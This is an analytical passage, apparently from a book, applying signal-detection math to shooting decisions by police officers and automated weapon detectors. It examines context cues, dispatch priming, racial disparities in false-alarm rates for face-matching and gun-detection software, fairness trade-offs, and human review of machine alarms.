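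## How context and prior information shift the decision to shoot

It sometimes makes sense for an officer's threshold for shooting to depend on the situation, because a man reaching into a bag is more likely to have a gun if he has just robbed a shop. The cost formula shows how much such information should lower the threshold for an officer or a machine.

### How far context should move a threshold

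The best criterion is ln β / d′, and β includes the odds against a threat. If the earlier detector, with d′ = 3 and a cost ratio of ten, moves from a place where one encounter in 10,000 involves a threat to a place where one in 100 does, the odds against a threat fall from 9,999 to 99, a factor of 101. The natural logarithm of 101 is 4.62, and dividing by d′ gives 1.54, so the best criterion falls by 1.54 standard deviations, from 3.84 to 2.30. The cost ratio cancels out of this difference, so people who disagree about that ratio should still agree about the size of the shift.

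The hit rate rises from 1% to 21%, while the false-alarm rate rises about 1,500-fold, from 5 per 100 million harmless people to 7 per 100,000. This trade-off is worthwhile in the more dangerous place because 97% of the alarms there are real.

The same rule applies to any single cue. If a cue is k times as common in encounters with a threat as in harmless ones, it should lower the criterion by ln k / d′. A cue that is equally common in both (k = 1) should not move the criterion. Context can also change how serious each kind of error is, as when a school empties at night, but most experiments hold this fixed.

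### Backgrounds that carry no information

In *Dangerous enough*, Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010) had 55 non-Black students play the shooter game twice with a 630-millisecond limit, once with ordinary scenes and once with dilapidated buildings, rubbish skips and subway stations covered in graffiti. Other students had rated the dilapidated scenes as more dangerous (6.3 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale), and a pilot study had found that objects were about equally easy to spot in both sets. Half the men were armed in each version, so k was 1.

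| Setting | Targets | Criterion (c) | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | White | 0.04 | 13.4% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary | Black | −0.11 | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Dangerous | White | −0.06 | 14.9% | 11.2% |
| Dangerous | Black | −0.10 | 14.7% | 10.1% |

Sensitivity was about 2.5 throughout. The racial gap disappeared in the dangerous setting because the students became more willing to shoot White men, not because they took more care with Black men. Correll and colleagues suggest that one strong sign of danger is enough to make people defensive and further signs add little. The statistical support is thin, because the change in the gap was barely significant (p = 0.047) and was no longer significant (p = 0.073) when the researchers put back two players they had excluded as outliers.

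Kahn and Davies (2017), in *What Influences Shooter Bias?*, found the reverse in two experiments. Their players were biased against Black targets in threatening neighbourhoods and threatening clothes, and less so in safe ones. In one experiment in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, race affected how players gathered evidence in both neutral and dangerous settings. By contrast, D'Addario (2018), in *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, describes a 2017 clothing study by Moore-Berg, Karpinski and Plant that found a racial gap when the men wore suits but none when they wore plain T-shirts. The Milwaukee officers showed a racial difference only with calm suspects, which also fits the idea that one strong cue reduces the effect of another.

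Correll and colleagues raise the possibility that weak cues add up while strong ones don't. That could reconcile the results, but it could also explain almost any pattern unless researchers measure the strength of each cue beforehand. The safest conclusion is that scenery can change who gets shot even when it doesn't indicate who is armed. D'Addario describes a similar effect of news stories in a 2013 study by Sim, Correll and Sadler. Players showed a pronounced racial bias after reading about Black criminals but none after reading about White criminals.

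### A report of a gun

Words from a dispatcher can have a much larger effect. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Paul Taylor, a researcher and former police officer, tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. Every officer heard that an unfamiliar White man was walking around a house and peering in the windows. About a third heard nothing more, a third also heard that he appeared to be holding a gun, and a third that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. In the video, the man quickly pulled either a phone or a handgun from his pocket and pointed it at the officer.

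Every officer who saw the handgun fired. Among those who saw the phone, 62% fired after a report of a gun, 28% after no report and 6% after a report of a phone. If the reports changed only the criterion for firing, the gun report lowered it by about 0.9 standard deviations and the phone report raised it by about 1.0. The racial gap among the 2002 students, measured in a different task, was 0.27 standard deviations.

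Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the 62% could be off by 13 percentage points either way, but the differences are too large for chance to explain. Police1's account was written before the study was published, and it first appeared in the newsletter of Force Science, a training organisation where Taylor taught.

Taylor assigned the reports at random, so they carried no information, but the officers could not know that. In real life, a gun is more likely to be present when one has been reported. The experiment therefore measures the damage a false report does, but it doesn't show that officers are wrong to listen to dispatchers. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and described the danger as "shooting before seeing", when an officer acts on what they expect instead of looking at the object.

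Johnson and colleagues tested informative reports. Before each turn of the shooter game, players read the man's race and sex, and on half the turns they also read that he was armed. Three quarters of the men reported as armed were armed, compared with a quarter of the others. Officers had a d′ of about 1.8, so their best criterion was about 1.2 lower with a weapon report than without one. From the average error rates, I estimate that officers lowered their criterion by about 0.36, and that students lowered theirs by 0.39 when their best shift was about 1.6.

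People moved in the right direction, but less than a third of the way. They also adjusted too little when Johnson and colleagues changed the points instead. In one block of turns, a miss lost five times as many points as a false alarm, and in the other, a false alarm lost five times as many as a miss. The students' criterion differed between the two blocks by only about a fifth as much as it should have.

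Even this limited reliance on the reports harmed unarmed men. Officers shot 13.3% of unarmed men without a weapon report and 21.7% of those wrongly reported as armed. For students, the figures were 18.5% and 29.2%. A player with a d′ of 1.8 who used the reports perfectly would make errors on 15% of turns, compared with 18% for one who ignored them, but would shoot 39% of the unarmed men wrongly reported as armed. Using a fairly reliable source well reduces total errors but concentrates them on the people it is wrong about.

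Without any information, students shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed White men. This gap vanished when a report told them the man's race in advance. Johnson and colleagues conclude that accurate information about race is enough to remove the bias. I'm less sure, because students who read only the man's race could also infer that he was probably unarmed.

### When guns are rare

In most shooter games, half the men are armed, a far higher share than police meet. In his master's thesis, D'Addario had 112 students play a game in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures showed a gun. False alarms generally fell as guns became rarer, as they should under the formula. But the students also shot armed Black men faster and more often than armed White men, and this bias generally grew as guns became rarer. The usual game may therefore understate the bias at realistic rates. This is only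 one thesis, though, and its lowest rate was 25%, so it is weak evidence about encounters where one person in a thousand is armed.

Studies of baggage screening have tested lower threat rates. In research that D'Addario reviews, reducing the share of bags with a forbidden item from 50% to 10% can raise the miss rate up to fivefold. Part of this increase is the proper response to a lower base rate. The rest occurs because searchers stop looking sooner, which reduces their sensitivity.

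### Tiredness and distraction

An officer's lack of sleep may affect who gets shot, even though it has no bearing on whether a suspect is armed. In *When Fatigue Turns Deadly*, Ma, Correll and colleagues (2013) gave the game to 224 police recruits on the first morning of training. Recruits who had slept about five and a quarter hours had an estimated criterion of −0.12 for Black targets and 0.00 for White ones, compared with −0.07 and −0.03 for those who had slept about eight hours. The result was borderline (p = 0.05), and the recruits' usual amount of sleep made no difference. Nervousness about the first day could also explain both the short sleep and the bias.

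Ma and colleagues think their separate experiment with 77 students partly resolves such doubts. A long, tiring colour-naming test increased the racial difference in speed from 19 to 34 milliseconds but did not affect errors.

Short sleep did not make the recruits more ready to shoot overall, but a whole night without sleep may do so. In *Sleep Deprivation and Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, participants who had stayed awake for 24 hours made more errors and were more likely to shoot unarmed targets than rested participants were.

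The best evidence about distraction comes from Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*. They analysed data from 122 students, of whom 54 had first practised for 116 turns. A recorded voice then read out a digit on every turn. The students ignored the digit in the easy version, said whether it was above or below five in the medium version, and compared it with the previous digit in the hard version.

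Among practised students, the gap in criterion between White and Black targets was 0.01 in the easy version, 0.13 in the medium one and 0.23 in the hard one. Among novices it was 0.34, 0.11 and 0.17. Practice removed the bias only for players who could give the game their full attention. The bias returned mainly because distracted players became more reluctant to shoot White men. Singh and colleagues point out that officers often have to decide when they are tired or afraid, and they recommend training under those conditions.

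### A false prior, a double count and a stand-in for race

Software doesn't tire, but like people, it can rely on bad information. A context cue that seems to justify a lower threshold can be misleading.

The simplest problem with prior information is that it can be false. Suppose someone sets the d′ = 3 detector's threshold for a rate of one threat in 100 encounters when the real rate is still one in 10,000. In 100 million encounters, the system stops about 2,100 threats and acts against 7,200 harmless people. The total harm is eight times that of a system that never acts.

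Reports of weapons are often false. The director of a Michigan emergency call centre told Johnson and colleagues that some callers invent a weapon to get a faster response. In 2014 a Cleveland officer shot Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. The caller had said the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not pass that on. Gillooly (2020), who studied how call-takers shape police encounters, recommends preserving the caller's uncertainty.

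If a report has only a one-in-ten chance of being true, and a true report means one threat in 100 encounters, the criterion should fall by 0.80 under the formula. Treating the report as certain would lower it by 1.54 and produce about 26 times as many false alarms.

Another mistake is to count the same cue twice. A network trained on pictures in which guns mostly appeared in alleys may give a phone a higher score in an alley. If operators also lower the threshold for alleys, the alley counts in both the score and the threshold. Suppose the score and the threshold each shift by the full 1.54 standard deviations, and 1 in 100 alley encounters involves a real threat. The detector then acts against 1.2% of harmless people in alleys, about 160 times as many as if the cue had counted once. The total harm from its errors is 12 times what it would be if it never acted.

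Testers can copy Correll and colleagues' method by pasting the same object into different backgrounds and checking whether the score changes. If it does, either operators should leave the background cue out of the threshold or developers should remove it from the score.

Double counting can also happen as information passes from person to person. Research summarised by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024) found that an officer is about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a mental health or public assault call as high priority at the scene if dispatch had rated it that way. Some of that agreement occurs because dispatchers are right. But anyone who treats the officer's rating as independent confirmation counts part of the caller's claim twice, and crime statistics built on such ratings may count it again.

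Neighbourhood can also be a proxy for race. Correll and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Terrill and Reisig of police in 24 patrol areas in Indiana and Florida. Officers used more force against Black suspects, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for neighbourhood disadvantage. This suggests that officers were responding to the neighbourhood, but Black residents still met more force because they were more likely to live in disadvantaged areas.

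A machine with a lower threshold in some districts would also produce a racial disparity in false alarms if the districts differed in racial makeup. Imagine two districts of equal size, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, with the threshold 1.54 lower in the first. Nearly all the false alarms occur there, so Black people make up about 80% of the harmless people the system acts against, though they are half the population. This happens without anyone entering race into the system, and the district's base rate may even be correct.

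The best argument for such a setting is that the residents are the most likely victims of the attackers the system would otherwise miss. That is a reason to ask them, but it isn't enough to justify a permanent setting. A district's base rate is an average that a harmless resident has done nothing to raise, and recorded crime partly reflects where police look. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is relevant to suspicion but not enough by itself.

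I would let a context cue move a threshold only if it passes these tests:

- Measurements from the place of use show that the cue is commoner in encounters with real threats.
- The score doesn't already include it.
- It concerns something happening now, such as shots that several people have heard, and not who lives there.
- It still predicts threats when testers compare people of the same race.

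### When context becomes a machine's setting

A false report to a police officer usually affects one call. In a machine, a location, alert level or reported weapon can become a setting, and a wrong setting affects every person the system sees until someone corrects it. A network of cameras using the d′ = 3 detector might see 10,000 harmless people a day. With its threshold set for one threat in 10,000 people, it would produce a false alarm about once in six years. If someone entered a false report that raised the assumed rate to one in 100, it would produce about five a week.

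Alert levels carry the same risk even when the alert is justified. On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were on high alert for retaliation, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. An Iranian crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a hostile target and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators blamed a misaligned radar and a failure of communication. An American strike was much more likely than on an ordinary night, but airliners were still taking off, so most of the objects over the city were harmless. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers without making the defences slower to fire at a missile.

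Designers can also make a setting expire after enough encounters without a threat. If one encounter in 100 involved a threat, the chance of 500 in a row without one would be only 0.7%, compared with 95% if the rate were one in 10,000. Several hundred encounters without a threat are therefore strong evidence that the higher setting is wrong, provided somebody would notice a missed threat. The camera network would collect that evidence in little more than an hour. This rule doesn't work for a report about one particular man, who may still be on his way, so a person needs to confirm or cancel such a setting.

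## How one machine threshold can give groups unequal error rates

A machine can treat groups differently even when one fixed threshold applies to everybody, if its scores run higher for one group than for another in the same circumstances. This is harder to see than a difference in alert levels or location settings, which anyone can look up.

### A shifted score works like a lower threshold

Suppose a gun detector has the same sensitivity as the students in the 2002 shooter experiment, d′ = 2.475, and a threshold midway between its average scores for harmless and armed people. It detects 89.2% of armed people and raises a false alarm on 10.8% of harmless ones. Now suppose it scores every member of one group 0.27 standard deviations too high, which was the gap between the students' criteria for White and Black targets. The unchanged threshold is then 0.97 standard deviations above that group's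 average harmless score instead of 1.24. The group's false-alarm rate rises to 16.7% and its hit rate to 93.4%.

Lowering the threshold by 0.27 for that group alone would have produced the same figures, and no one could tell the two apart from a log of the alarms. For the rest of the population, a score at the threshold is as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless person. For the group with inflated scores, it is only about half as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless person (e^(−0.27 × 2.475) = 0.51), so the system acts against its members on weaker evidence.

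The same flaw raises false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. The detector with d′ = 3 from the earlier example, set for one threat in 10,000 encounters, raises about 5 false alarms per 100 million harmless people. A shift of 0.27 increases that to about 20. At a lenient setting, the same shift raised false alarms by only half, so a tester who checks only lenient settings could badly underestimate the difference between groups.

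### Leaving race out of the inputs

Software can produce such a shift without receiving a person's race. Suppose a detector learned from robbery footage to add 0.9 standard deviations to the score of anyone wearing a hood, and that half of one group and a fifth of another wear hoods. Their average scores then differ by 0.27 standard deviations. If the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 10.8% for bare-headed people, the rates for the two groups are about 24% and 16%. Removing race from the inputs can't fix this difference, because the detector never received it. A camera image also shows skin, and the contrast between a dark phone and the hand holding it could raise or lower the score.

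Maryland's inspector general for education took a different view after police drew guns on a Black student at Kenwood High School. People had complained that the school's Omnilert software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The Banner reported that investigators found the software "did not show any bias" because it considers neither race nor gender and focuses only on a moving object. By that reasoning, the hood detector would be unbiased too. But the finding concerns the software's inputs, and the bias that matters to a student is a difference in its outputs. The Banner did not mention any comparison of false-alarm rates by race.

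The investigators may well be right that the student's hand position triggered the alarm, but that doesn't show whether a lighter hand in the same position would have scored as high. One alarm on one Black student can't establish bias either. The student's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubted that the technology was suitable for dark-skinned people and asked whether the principal would have reported White students. Testing the software wouldn't answer his question about the principal, who passed on the alarm.

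Baltimore County's thousands of mostly false alerts already held much of the data needed for a proper test of whether false-alarm rates differed by race. Recording the apparent race of the person in each of 1,000 randomly chosen alerts would give each group's share to within about three percentage points. Those shares should be compared with the shares in randomly chosen frames from the same cameras, since enrolment figures don't show who spends time in front of them. If Black students made up 40% of the people in the random frames and 55% of those in the false alerts, their false-alarm rate would be about 1.8 times everyone else's.

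To find out why error rates differ between groups, testers would need to photograph the same phone in the same pose and light, held by people with different skin tones, and compare the scores. The shooter experiments tested human players in much the same way.

### Same scene, different answer

Researchers have run such tests on AI models that judge danger from pictures or text. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, asked four models to classify street photographs from 56 cities as safe or unsafe. They repeated the task, telling the models to answer as a person of a particular sex, age or race. All four models called more scenes unsafe when answering as a woman than as a man. Answers given as a Black or Native American person often differed most from the models' answers with no persona.

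One sentence in the prompt moved the threshold while the photograph stayed the same. The persona is the viewer, not someone in the picture, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the models find Black people threatening. Answers given without a persona agreed most closely with the male persona's, so leaving it out didn't give a neutral viewpoint.

The models also had a very strict threshold for reporting danger. Human raters judged 51% of the scenes unsafe, but GPT-5.1 called only 18.7% unsafe. Beneduce and colleagues' published averages imply that it caught roughly 31% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.0. A company that built a patrol camera on this model would get that strict threshold without choosing it.

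All four models scored lower in the Global South on F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms. This was partly because unsafe scenes were more common there and the models missed unsafe scenes in every region. Different base rates alone can therefore produce a gap in a combined score, so testers need to report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for each group.

Models that grade emergency calls are closer to the decision to send armed officers. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, grade transcripts of invented calls from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (an immediate specialist response). Each of the fifteen scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail. In five scenarios, that detail was whether the caller described the suspect as a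 Black man or gave no race. Each model graded every version thirty times in English and thirty times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 gradings.

The effects of race were small and went in both directions. On average, the racial description moved a model's grade up or down by 0.082 of a level, compared with 0.117 for gender and 0.193 for signs that a person was Muslim. In the English call about a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, describing him as Black raised the grade by 0.116, roughly equivalent to one call in nine moving up a level. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, the same description lowered the grade by 0.220. Across the five English scenarios, the net effect was a reduction of about 0.03.

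The 0.082 figure is rough. The comparison was with a suspect of unstated race, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a Black suspect compared with a White one. The figure also averages the sizes of the shifts, ignoring their direction, which counts ordinary variation in the answers as bias.

The study shows more clearly which calls are vulnerable. The average shift across all three kinds of detail was 0.015 when violence was in progress and 0.207 when the call left the danger unclear. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from unclear calls. Similarly, the suspect's race affected the Milwaukee officers only when he was calm. A test of mostly obvious emergencies would show almost no bias, because the evidence in those calls is far above any threshold.

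### The UK police threshold

The clearest evidence that the choice of threshold changes a racial gap in error rates comes from face-matching software used by UK police. The software scores how alike two faces are, not how dangerous anyone is, but as with a threat detector, a high score can send officers to the wrong person. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned.

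The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran the test for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL reused photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets from a 2022 test of other software, and searched for these people among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the person's own photograph was in the database, and finding it counted as a hit. In 3,914 searches it was not, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false alarm.

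| Threshold | Hit rate, White | Hit rate, Black | False-alarm rate, White | False-alarm rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 narrows the gap in false alarm rates between Black and White people from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but increases the ratio from about 4 to more than 100. The exact ratio is meaningless because the 0.04% rate for White people has a standard error as large as itself. At 0.90, there are no false alarms, but the software now finds Black people less often than White people when they are in the database. If Black people's scores were simply shifted upward, their hit rate would be higher too. Instead, their wrong matches score too high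 and their right ones too low, so the software is worse at telling the two apart for Black faces.

The racial averages also combine very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce it, but they reversed the decision the next month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained about losing leads. The Home Office and the chiefs' council have refused to disclose the current threshold. However, the Home Office says the hit rate at the operational setting is over 99%. In NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds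 of about 0.80 or below, where the racial gap is large.

The potential matches included false ones, so the fall from 56% to 14% may overstate the loss of correct matches. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only about 7 percentage points. Police pictures are often much blurrier than NPL's, so the hit rate probably falls further in real searches. The figures don't show how much of the fall to 14% came from failing to find suspects and how much from keeping innocent people off the list, which the chiefs needed to know to weigh one against the other.

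As of November 2026, the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A police inspectorate found this in a report described in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software.

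In these searches, a false alarm harms someone whose photograph is in the database, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect, so the make-up of the wrong matches also depends on whom police look for. NPL estimated that at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top matches if police searched equally often for each group, and 9% if they searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. NPL concludes that the choice of searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias, which is true of the overall make-up of the wrong matches. But Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation, so their share of the wrong matches would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

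### When a gap counts as fair

NPL calls a system equitable if it meets any of three conditions: results don't vary between groups, the variation isn't statistically significant, or the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The second condition is easier to meet with a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, the false-alarm rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the test included only 60 Black women, and NPL judged the variation not statistically significant.

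NPL's 2023 test of the live cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police had a similar weakness. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, the test found a statistically significant racial imbalance at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, no significant imbalance at 0.60 to 0.62, and no false alarms from 0.64. The result for 0.60 to 0.62 was based on eight false alarms. If four of the eight had involved Black people, who were 28% of those tested, their false-alarm rate would have been 2.6 times everyone else's, and the difference would still not have been significant.

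A practical-difference standard can be stricter than a significance test if it requires counting the people affected. At a threshold of 0.6, the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. Shaun Thompson, an activist who is suing the force after a false match, says officers detained him for half an hour while he proved who he was. A society might decide that a racial gap within ten such stops a year is tolerable. If an armed turret made the same ten errors, it would shoot at ten people, and a racial gap among them would matter under any sensible standard.

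### Why the fairness standards conflict

So far, the base rate of threats has been the same in every group. If it differs, a system cannot meet every reasonable standard of fairness, even if its scores are perfectly honest. Let p be a group's base rate, H its hit rate and A its false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value, V, is the share of alarms that are real:

V = pH / [pH + (1 − p)A]

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

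A = H × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V]

If a system catches the same share of threats in two groups, and the same share of its alarms are real in each, but threats are more common in one group, its false-alarm rates must differ. Suppose threats make up 1 in 100 encounters in one group and 1 in 200 in the other, and in both groups the system catches 80% of threats and half of its alarms are real. Then it acts against 0.81% of harmless people in the first group and 0.40% in the second. If a designer instead sets both false-alarm rates to 0.5%, and the system still catches 80% of threats, 62% of alarms are real in the first group and only 45% in the second.

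Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this result in 2017 after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher-risk. The program's maker replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both races. Both claims were largely correct, because a rating that is equally reliable for two groups with different rates of recorded reoffending will almost inevitably have different error rates for them.

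Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores alone, before anyone picks a threshold.

1. Suppose that each score is a true probability within each group, so a group's average score equals its base rate, p.
2. Suppose also that threats have the same average score, a, in both groups, and harmless people the same average score, b.
3. Then p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).
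4. The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too.

The only exception is a perfect detector, which gives every threat a 1 and every harmless person a 0.

The cost formula favors one side of this conflict because it sets the same minimum probability of a threat for everybody. If race predicts threat, the formula treats race as one more cue. With d′ = 2.475, a group with twice the odds of a threat would have a criterion 0.28 lower. The objections to a permanently lower threshold for a whole district apply equally to a lower threshold for a racial group.

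For systems that use force, equal false-alarm rates seem the better standard, because nearly everyone such a system meets is harmless. When threats are rare, little is lost by letting predictive values differ between groups. If the base rates in two groups were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the d′ = 3 detector at its neutral threshold would have predictive values of 0.14% and 0.07%. Few people would think equalising those two values justified unequal false-alarm rates.

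A designer can meet a standard of equal false-alarm rates by raising the rate for the group with the lower one, which helps nobody. A separate cap on each group's false-alarm rate prevents this.

### Separate thresholds or a better detector

If the only problem is that one group's scores are too high, a separate threshold for that group fixes it completely. In the opening example, raising the group's threshold by 0.27 brings its false-alarm rate back to 10.8% and its hit rate back to 89.2%. But the system must then know each person's race when it decides, so a camera would need a second classifier to guess race, and that classifier would also make errors. In the United States, a public body using separate thresholds would also be classifying people by race, which courts permit only for a compelling reason and by narrowly drawn means.

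When sensitivity differs between groups, separate thresholds can equalise one error rate only by widening the gap in the other. In NPL's data, White women had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 98.6% at a threshold of 0.80. For Black women to have the same false-alarm rate, their threshold would have to be somewhere between 0.85 and 0.90, a range over which their hit rate falls from 98.0% to 90.1%. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 that a designer can equalise both rates by making some decisions at random, but generally by making the system worse for the group it recognises better.

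Better data avoids that trade. Developers can reduce the shift by adding pictures of people whom the software scores too high holding harmless objects. They can also improve the detector overall, which makes any remaining shift matter less. The table shows a shift of 0.27 with the threshold at the midpoint.

| Sensitivity (d′) | False-alarm rate, other people | False-alarm rate, group with inflated scores | Ratio |
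|---|---|---|---|
| 2.475 | 10.8% | 16.7% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.3 |

The ratio grows as the detector improves, while the number of extra people it acts against by mistake falls from about 59 per 1,000 to about 2. This helps explain how excellent software can have alarming ratios. In March 2025, the best face matcher's false-match rate was 358 times as high among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp. An auditor needs both the ratio and the count, because a vendor can report only the one that looks better.

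The Home Office has bought Idemia software to replace the police software. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it found every person and raised no false alarms, for any group, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on the software's scale. When there are no errors, the fairness standards no longer conflict, as the proof allows. But NPL used the same 401 people and the same clear photographs as before, and gaps between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, the false-alarm rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7727, the software found 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people.

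Blurred pictures lower the scores of true matches, so forces that want more leads will again have a reason to lower the threshold. The new software's results will stay even across groups only if forces don't lower it. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post by the UK's data regulator, reports that Essex Police stopped using its live cameras when it found possible accuracy and bias problems.

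## What changes when a person checks the alarm

Face-matching software only produces a list of candidates, and an investigator looks at the faces before anyone makes an arrest. With school gun detectors and many weapons, a person also makes the final check. This check can remove nearly all the false alarms, but the person also has a threshold for accepting a match or threat as real, and the machine's alarm changes that threshold.

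### Two detectors in series

When one encounter in 10,000 involves a threat, only one in 717 alarms from the detector with d′ = 3 and a neutral threshold is real. Suppose a reviewer checks every alarm, recognises every real threat and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. About 14 of the 716 false alarms that accompany each real one get through, so armed officers still respond to about 14 false alarms for every gun they find. For half the confirmed alarms to be real, the reviewer could wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 716, or 0.14%.

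When the reviewer sees only what the machine has flagged, their hit rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. A reviewer who recognises 90% of real threats lowers the overall hit rate from 93% to 84%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 6.7% to 0.13%. Together they perform like a single detector with a d′ of about 4.

A person who checks alarms cannot catch a threat the machine missed. Matthews reported that a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the gunman's pistol. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, a reviewer could not have helped, because the software raised no alarm.

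The multiplication also assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms one in 1,000 ordinary false alarms, but one false alarm in 50 shows an object that anybody would mistake for a gun. The reviewer then confirms about 2.1% of all false alarms. Nearly all of these are lookalikes, which the reviewer would still confirm after studying the same picture more carefully.

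### How far an alarm should move the reviewer

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work out how a person should combine an alarm with what they see for themselves. The alarm is one more piece of evidence, so it changes the likelihood ratio β that the person should demand from their own observation:

β after an alarm = β × (machine's false-alarm rate / machine's hit rate)

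β after silence = β × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate)

In one example, person and machine both have a d′ of 1, signals are as common as non-signals, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Working alone, the person should use a criterion of −0.69. An alarm should lower it to −1.32, and silence should raise it to 0.31. The factor by which β changes depends only on the machine's performance, so a cautious reviewer and one who is quick to call a threat should adjust by the same factor.

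Suppose the school district would accept 20 armed confrontations with harmless pupils for each extra gun found. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a threat, a person watching the cameras unaided should use a β of 500. An alarm from the d′ = 3 detector divides that by 14, to about 36. If the reviewer's own d′ is also 3, the best criterion falls from 2.07 to 1.19. The reviewer then confirms 62% of the real threats the detector flags and 0.35% of its false alarms, passing on about four false alarms for each real threat.

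A reviewer with the same eyesight who forgets how rare guns are, and treats each alarm as equally likely to be real or false, would set the criterion at −1.0 instead. That reviewer would confirm nearly every real threat but also 31% of the false alarms, or about 220 false alarms for each real threat.

Meyer and Kuchar also ask how much the pair can gain at best. If the machine passed on its full score and the two had independent information, their combined sensitivity would be the square root of d′(person)² + d′(machine)². A bare alarm carries less information than a score, and they found that a close approximation is

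combined d′ = √[d′(person)² + d′(machine)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(machine)]

| Machine's d′ | Person's d′ | Best combined d′ | Gain over the better one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.91 | 0.91 |

A reviewer much worse than the machine adds almost nothing, and one who gives the alarm the wrong weight can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two would alone. These figures are upper limits for a school system because they assume the person also watches when there is no alarm. Using the full score would raise the last row from 3.91 to 4.24, which is a reason to show it to reviewers who understand it.

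In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people rarely gave the aid the right weight. They usually moved their criterion in the correct direction but not far enough, much as the police officers did with weapon reports. When the aid was useless, they gave it too much weight. In a simulated production task, people kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the machinery.

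### False-alarm fatigue

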